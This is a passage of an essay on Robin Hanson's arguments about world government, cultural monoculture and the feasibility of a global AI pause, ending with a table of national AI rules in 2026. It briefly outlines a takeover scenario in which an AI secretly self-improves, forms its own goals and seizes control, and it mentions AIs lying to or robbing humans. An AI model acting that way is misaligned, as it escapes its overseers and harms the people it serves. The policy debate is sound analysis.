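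The lack of a trend is a fair reply to people who say the world is already growing more vulnerable, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, because a single discovery could be a black ball without any gradual rise in vulnerability beforehand. One reader also pointed out that lethality per dollar matters little when thieves can steal a weapon someone else paid to build.

Hanson also objects that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme and unlikely stories can support more governance or less, and he sees no good way to weigh them. That caution also applies to his own story about a government that kills itself after thousands of years. He concludes that improving governance should be the priority, so that people can have its benefits at less risk.

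Several readers of the suicide post thought Hanson had the danger backwards. One wrote that war between states is the main cause of mass death, so humanity needs to disarm, just as someone who fears suicide should not keep a gun. Another noticed that most of the mass suicides Hanson had linked to happened after a community lost a battle and chose death over capture. A third answered that killing everyone would take detailed monitoring and control. A world government that disarmed countries would still arm the forces that enforce its own rules.

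Hanson makes the main concession to these readers in his own post, where he writes that the danger to a nuclear nation grows with the number of people who can push the button, and that a power can be large enough for its suicide to destroy civilization too. His claim that survivors replace the fallen applies only if the fallen do not also kill the survivors, which is at best uncertain in a nuclear war between the largest powers.

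Competition can also have bad results without killing anyone. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land. He suggests that in the far future, competition to settle space could favor beings that care only about reproducing and claiming more territory.

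Assadi thinks three things could stop such competition: a world government, strong coordination between states, or weapons that favor defense so heavily that each society can ignore its rivals. If competition wins whenever all three are absent, someone who gives each an even chance of arising if the others have failed must accept at least a 12.5 percent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi does not say such a future would be bad, but his argument shows that the survivors may not preserve much that people now value, a possibility Hanson leaves out when he praises selection.

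### From suicide to monoculture

Hanson's later writing is more about gradual decline than sudden ruin. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) attacks the "long reflection", the idea that humanity, once safe from extinction, should spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling space. Its supporters include the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Hanson quotes proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years.

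Hanson objects that most irreversible change comes from many small local choices that happen to go the same way. Preventing it would require controlling far more than a few dangerous technologies, and he thinks such control would amount to "world government". He fears that people would get used to a static world and come to see it as proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. One critic replied that this would still be better than some of the alternatives, and that most people in history lived in nearly static societies. The second point rather supports Hanson's fear that people would settle into the reflection permanently.

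By 2024 Hanson was saying that competition no longer protected cultures from harmful changes. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he says that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They lived close to subsistence, so those that made bad changes soon suffered from famine, disease or invasion. Today's cultures are few, large, rich and mostly at peace. They still change quickly, but little removes the harmful changes. Hanson calls this undirected change cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops*, he describes the result as "a single dominant elite world monoculture".

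With fewer cultures, people have fewer failures to learn from. If 1 percent of cultures failed each decade, a world of 200,000 cultures would lose 2,000 per decade, while a world of seven would lose one about every 140 years.

Hanson compares civilizations to companies. He says that most innovation in an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones, and that attempts to repair a firm's culture usually fail even though managers can hire, fire and give orders. Nobody has that much power over a civilization's culture. The comparison has limits, since a failed firm's staff can find other jobs and its customers can shop elsewhere.

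*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post by a puzzled listener, raises a good objection. If liberal societies have too few children and the Amish eventually replace them, selection is working, so it is unclear why Hanson calls this a failure of selection. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their own culture that would be lost, and that the fall of such a global culture would probably be widely destructive. The first answer is an ordinary preference for one's own way of life. The second repeats the argument about correlated error and does not depend on liking the culture that falls.

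In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson discussed a danger of futarchy, a form of government he invented and has long promoted, in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies that best achieve them. He had earlier feared that a world government might decay, destroy itself or forbid the settlement of space. He had not thought these dangers were close, because current forms of government seem unable to manage a whole world and would probably not last long if they tried.

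A world futarchy might be competent enough to last, so its goals would matter a great deal. Hanson fears that if its goal were to preserve itself while keeping residents content, it could block every rival while the population shrank comfortably toward extinction. He thinks the same competence might save humanity if the goal were better, such as one that a collapsing civilization could not meet. His earlier argument was about the danger of bad judgment, but good judgment used to pursue a bad goal is also dangerous, and rivals are the remedy for both.

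### Without a world government

Hanson's suicide post is about central government and mentions other governance mechanisms only in passing. An informal consensus of the kind he sees among elites is much weaker. A world government could send police or soldiers to stop a country that defied it, while editors and professors can only disapprove. If each of 195 countries had just a 2 percent chance of ignoring a ruinous consensus, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would ignore it would be about 98 percent.

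So if the harm stays within borders, an informal consensus is unlikely to ruin every country at once. The milder argument, that the world tries too few policies and learns too slowly, is more plausible. Other countries learn from a holdout only if it can carry out the alternative and they are willing to consider the results. A small country may be unable to develop a new kind of reactor on its own, and few governments looked to Belarus for lessons about COVID.

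Informal elite agreement is in one way more dangerous than a formal world government. The readers who trusted institutions to dampen bad moods were thinking of elections and legislatures, but elite opinion can change without going through either. In March 2020, for example, most governments tightened their pandemic rules within the same two weeks. People may also be unable to escape a bad policy by moving. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* warns that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government, and the same is true if every country they might move to has the same rules.

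An informal consensus is easy to defy, which is a weakness when harm crosses borders, as some people fear it would with advanced AI. A single holdout may be enough to cause a disaster. The consensus could therefore prevent many of the experiments Hanson wants and still fail to stop the one that endangers everybody.

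## Whether AI could be restricted everywhere at once

Hanson connected his ideas about the world elite and world government to AI policy in a 2023 interview on Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency. His best-known posts on those subjects do not discuss AI policy. The hosts had recently interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who told them that AI would kill everyone, and wanted to hear from someone who disagreed. They also asked Hanson about a new open letter, signed by Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak among others, that called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hanson said he would not support such a pause even if governments could enforce it worldwide.

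### Why Hanson expects a pause to last

Part of Hanson's reason is that he finds Yudkowsky's scenario unlikely. In that scenario, one AI system finds a way to improve itself that works better than anything the rest of the world is doing, and it improves enormously before its owners notice. Along the way it becomes an agent with its own plans, its goals change until they have nothing to do with people, and it takes over. Hanson doubts several of these steps, and he doubts much more that all of them would happen.

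Hanson expects many AIs, which would need law to keep the peace among themselves. He compares humans in such a world to retirees. Workers could rob retirees, but they don't, because the same law protects everyone and each worker would fear being robbed next. The comparison holds only while AIs depend on the same courts and property rights as people. AIs with separate institutions could rob humans without putting each other at risk.

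Hanson also thinks a six-month pause would teach people hardly anything. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more later. But he thinks they will learn mainly by using AI. He told the Bankless hosts that the main purpose of a short pause would be to give governments time to pass a law extending it.

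Hanson expects a law restricting AI to work as nuclear regulation did. He says that from about 1970 regulators let safety requirements for reactors grow until they cancelled out any cost advantage, and that people accepted this because they were still afraid. He thinks it will be decades at least before anyone can give people the reassurance they want about AI. Their underlying fear is that AIs will be different from them, want different things and outcompete them. No safety test could remove that fear, and Hanson himself thinks all three are likely in the long run.

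Elite agreement of the kind Hanson saw during COVID could lead countries everywhere to restrict AI. He thinks people like making decisions worldwide because it feels like solving problems such as global warming and overfishing together. But a world that decides everything together can also reject one technology after another and "shame anybody who tries" to use them.

Hanson thinks this could go on for thousands of years. Eventually someone would want to send a colony to another star, and the colonists' descendants could change beyond anyone's control and come back to contest power at home. A world used to deciding everything together would have good reason to forbid the trip. Hanson calls the result a "quiet" civilization, one that stays in one place for its whole history, and he sees a ban on AI as one of many choices that could lead there. He acknowledges that the alternative would include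 alienation, conflict and perhaps war.

The argument is weakest where it extrapolates from a few rejected technologies to thousands of years of stagnation. If the consensus had a 10 percent chance of breaking down in any century, its chance of lasting 5,000 years would be 0.9^50, or about half a percent. Hanson uses the same kind of arithmetic to show that a world government would eventually destroy itself, and it equally implies that a permanent ban would eventually fail.

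### A hard technology to ban

In the same interview, Hanson said that AI "looks like a hard technology to ban". The largest companies may have the best systems, but the basic software is public. If governments forbade projects costing more than a billion dollars, many cheaper ones would continue. If other countries did not join a pause, the main effect would be that the United States would lose its lead.

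Whether Hanson contradicts himself depends on what a ban would have to achieve. Nuclear regulation only had to make reactors too expensive for most utilities, not stop every reactor. Similar rules could discourage Google and Microsoft, which are easy to watch, while small projects continued. Elite disapproval could plausibly achieve that, and the world would then lose much of what Hanson hopes to get from AI. A quiet civilization would have to stop every project able to build advanced AI, and his own remarks about public software are a strong reason to doubt that it could.

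How long a spending limit would work depends on how fast AI becomes cheaper. If the cost of building a given system halved every year, a billion-dollar system would cost about a million dollars after ten years, and the limit would stop almost nobody. The same fall would take fifty years if the cost halved every five years. Hanson's fear of a lasting ban is more reasonable if progress is slow, and a successful ban would itself slow progress.

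### The record of blocked changes

In *This Time Is Always Different*, an Overcoming Bias post from around June 2026, Hanson argues that nearly every big change of the last few centuries was unprecedented in some respect, and that the people who resisted each one had usually welcomed earlier ones. He says regions that blocked a change did badly on average, so he would need concrete reasons to think AI is unusually dangerous before he would resist it.

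Supporters of a pause give many reasons why AI differs from earlier changes, including that AIs will be more powerful, that they might lie, and that the change will be faster. Hanson rejects some of these, such as the claims that AIs will merge into a single agent or amount to an alien species. He accepts that others describe real differences, but says earlier changes had unprecedented features too. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants because companies train them on human writing, from which they inherit human values. He would insure people against losing their jobs and use legal liability to discourage the worst outcomes.

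Hanson also objects to a pause in particular. He says that no committee with the power to hold back a big change has ever waited until the change looked good and then allowed it, and that committees typically keep blocking a change until outside forces unblock it. The powers a committee would need for a global pause also seem "scary huge" to him.

The claim about committees has at least one exception. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead under safety rules, and the US government later relaxed its version of those rules. The US also paused funding for some dangerous virus research in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. Hanson could fairly reply that both pauses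 covered a narrow set of experiments. The people who decided at Asilomar when to resume were also largely those who wanted to do the work, and a committee set up by people who fear AI would have less reason to hurry.

One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias raised a better objection, which is that his evidence comes from regions that blocked a change while others went ahead, but a global pause would leave no region outside it to show what is lost by waiting. The reader asked what evidence gathered before anyone deployed the technology could ever outweigh the evidence from those regions.

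This objection both supports and weakens Hanson's argument. Suppose a technology adds one percentage point to growth each year. A country that refuses it for thirty years ends up about 26 percent poorer than its neighbours, and its citizens can see the gap. If every country refuses, everyone ends up about 26 percent poorer than they would have been and nobody can tell, so the mistake could last much longer. But countries that fell behind also lost wars, trade and talented people to those that went ahead. A global pause would not cause those losses, so the record of regional refusals probably exaggerates the harm one would do.

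The record also leaves out the worst possibilities. If a change had ever killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Another reader pointed out that when opponents of a change are right they usually win, so the changes that went ahead are a flattering sample. (The reader still thought that people who fear AI are probably wrong.)

Hanson grants some risk that AIs will kill their human ancestors but says "that's hardly something to expect". When a reader disagreed, someone replied that expecting an event means giving it more than a 50 percent chance. By that standard, a person could put the chance of extinction at 40 percent and still not expect it, so not expecting extinction is no reason to go ahead. A commenter on *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the crux of the whole disagreement is how special AI is compared with other technologies.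 That seems right, and counting past technologies cannot settle how special AI is.

### Restraint without a police state

Jeffrey Heninger also thinks societies can stop a technology for decades, but he finds this reassuring. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (AI Impacts, 2023), he imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, regulators made plants uneconomical, growth was probably a little slower, and other industries carried on.

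Heninger was answering people, such as the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought a long halt to AI would end in disaster or tyranny. Hanson was not among them. Alexander had put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent, but he thought that without AI there was a better than even chance of death or severe decline within a century. Heninger thinks the estimate for a world without AI is far too high. He lists technologies that existing institutions have held back, including geoengineering, human genetic modification and vaccine challenge trials.

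Heninger also offers a different answer to Hanson's original puzzle of why other countries don't take up what America gives up. He says that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that such clusters are difficult to build. When regulation destroys one, it usually doesn't move abroad. A single country can therefore stop progress in a field almost everywhere, even without a world elite. This explains stalled invention better than the lack of copying, since Heninger himself says that countries copy an existing technology much more easily, and nuclear reactors already existed in 1970.

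Heninger points out that at several stages of the AI supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, and that the chips are expensive and easy to track. He expects software to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talent would leave. He admits that finished AI systems are easy to copy and that researchers can work from anywhere. One of his examples is also a warning, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them.

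Most of his evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years. He thinks that over a thousand years, an institution that uses little force and persuades each new generation would last longer than a police state. Hanson fears this kind of institution, one that lasts because people like it. So the two largely agree about what societies can do, but disagree about whether a future without advanced AI would be acceptable.

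The argument that a ban needs tyranny is still common. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, and that the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a detailed international agreement under which governments would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a cluster costs roughly half a million dollars, so inspectors would have to visit universities and small companies as well as large ones. That is very intrusive for the people who own such machines, but it is much less than monitoring everybody.

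### The case for a shared halt

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, disagrees with Hanson about almost every part of this, though she was writing about people around her and not about him. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says that the stakes of over-regulating AI are tiny compared with the stakes of under-regulating it. She also thinks that if people stopped AI development, there would be little risk that they wouldn't restart it for an extremely long time, because they are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

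Nuclear power is a problem for her view, since much of the West stopped starting new reactors for decades even though nobody had forgotten about them. But France and China built them, and a technology with far larger rewards would tempt many more countries to defect. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous post by wolajacy (2026), gives a reason for pessimism that doesn't involve elites. It argues that recent progress has depended on a surge of investment and will be difficult to restart once investors lose momentum. That could delay AI for years, though not obviously for centuries.

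Other supporters of a pause have tried to design a temporary one. Eli Lifland (2026) proposes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland was replying to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

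A single company could also pause first. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which the company stops research on new capabilities, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if others do not follow. This is a reasonable answer to Hanson's point about losing a lead, because the company would lose only the time the trial takes. But Irving acknowledges that the evidence on whether others are following would be ambiguous, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. Hanson would presumably expect governments to be worse at acting on it, and to find another reason to wait.

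In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, counts "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it, among three things that make advanced AI safer. Societies can have that ability and rarely use it, but Hanson worries that whoever holds "scary huge" powers will not give them up. This disagreement is about how far to trust the people in charge, so evidence about the risk from AI would not settle it.

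### What governments had done by late 2026

National rules on AI use similar words but impose very different duties, which suggests that elite opinion is not already pushing regulators toward one policy.

| Place | Main binding duties | In force | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Bans on some uses; documentation and safety duties for makers of general-purpose models | Bans since February 2025, model duties since August 2025 | Fines on model makers of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, since August 2026 |
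| United States | No general federal law; California makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | California's law since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
| China | Security reviews and registration for public AI services; labels on AI-made content | Since August 2023; labels since September 2025 | Regulators can suspend a service |
| South Korea | Labels; risk management for "high-impact" systems | Since January 2026 | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after at least a year's grace |
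| Japan | A general duty to cooperate with government policy | Since 2025 | No fines; guidance and advice |

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the largest European fine for a model maker would be $300 million, about 15,000 times the largest South Korean fine. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to sixteen months. That proposal does not fit very well with Hanson's account of safety rules that only ever tighten.

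The shared vocabulary of AI ethics predates most AI laws. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, but no principle appeared in all of them, and the guidelines differed on what each principle required. In 2023 the United States, China and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from advanced AI but did not require its signatories to act. Elites talking to one another could easily produce this sort of agreement, but Hanson fears a common obligation, which would be much harder to reach.

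American policy was still unsettled. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei wanted a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, expected the debate to continue in Congress, which Democrats would control from January.

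The closest case to a sudden worldwide restriction came from one government acting alone. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that on 12 June 2026 the United States told Anthropic to limit its two most powerful models to US nationals. Even Anthropic's foreign employees were to lose access. The order rested on export controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, and the company responded by switching both models off for every customer. Customers worldwide lost access at once, although no foreign regulator had agreed to the restriction. When a few companies in one country supply the best systems, that country can restrict those systems everywhere without global consensus, but it cannot stop other countries from building their own.

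Prominent people have asked for more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. They closely resemble the world elite Hanson describes. The conditions would worry him as well, because requiring broad consensus lets a determined minority keep a ban in place. But none of the five governments in the table has adopted the prohibition.

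Hanson's theory has not yet failed here, because it requires elites to agree first, and they plainly disagree about AI. Hinton wants a prohibition, while Amodei rejects even a pause. The five governments already have the same policy on the question Hanson cares about most, since none of them forbids companies to train more capable AI. Competition between countries explains that at least as well as elite opinion does. If elite opinion turned against AI development, governments could act together quickly, as they did in March 2020. But a lockdown needed only police and public cooperation, while a lasting ban on AI would need inspectors wherever there are enough chips to train it.
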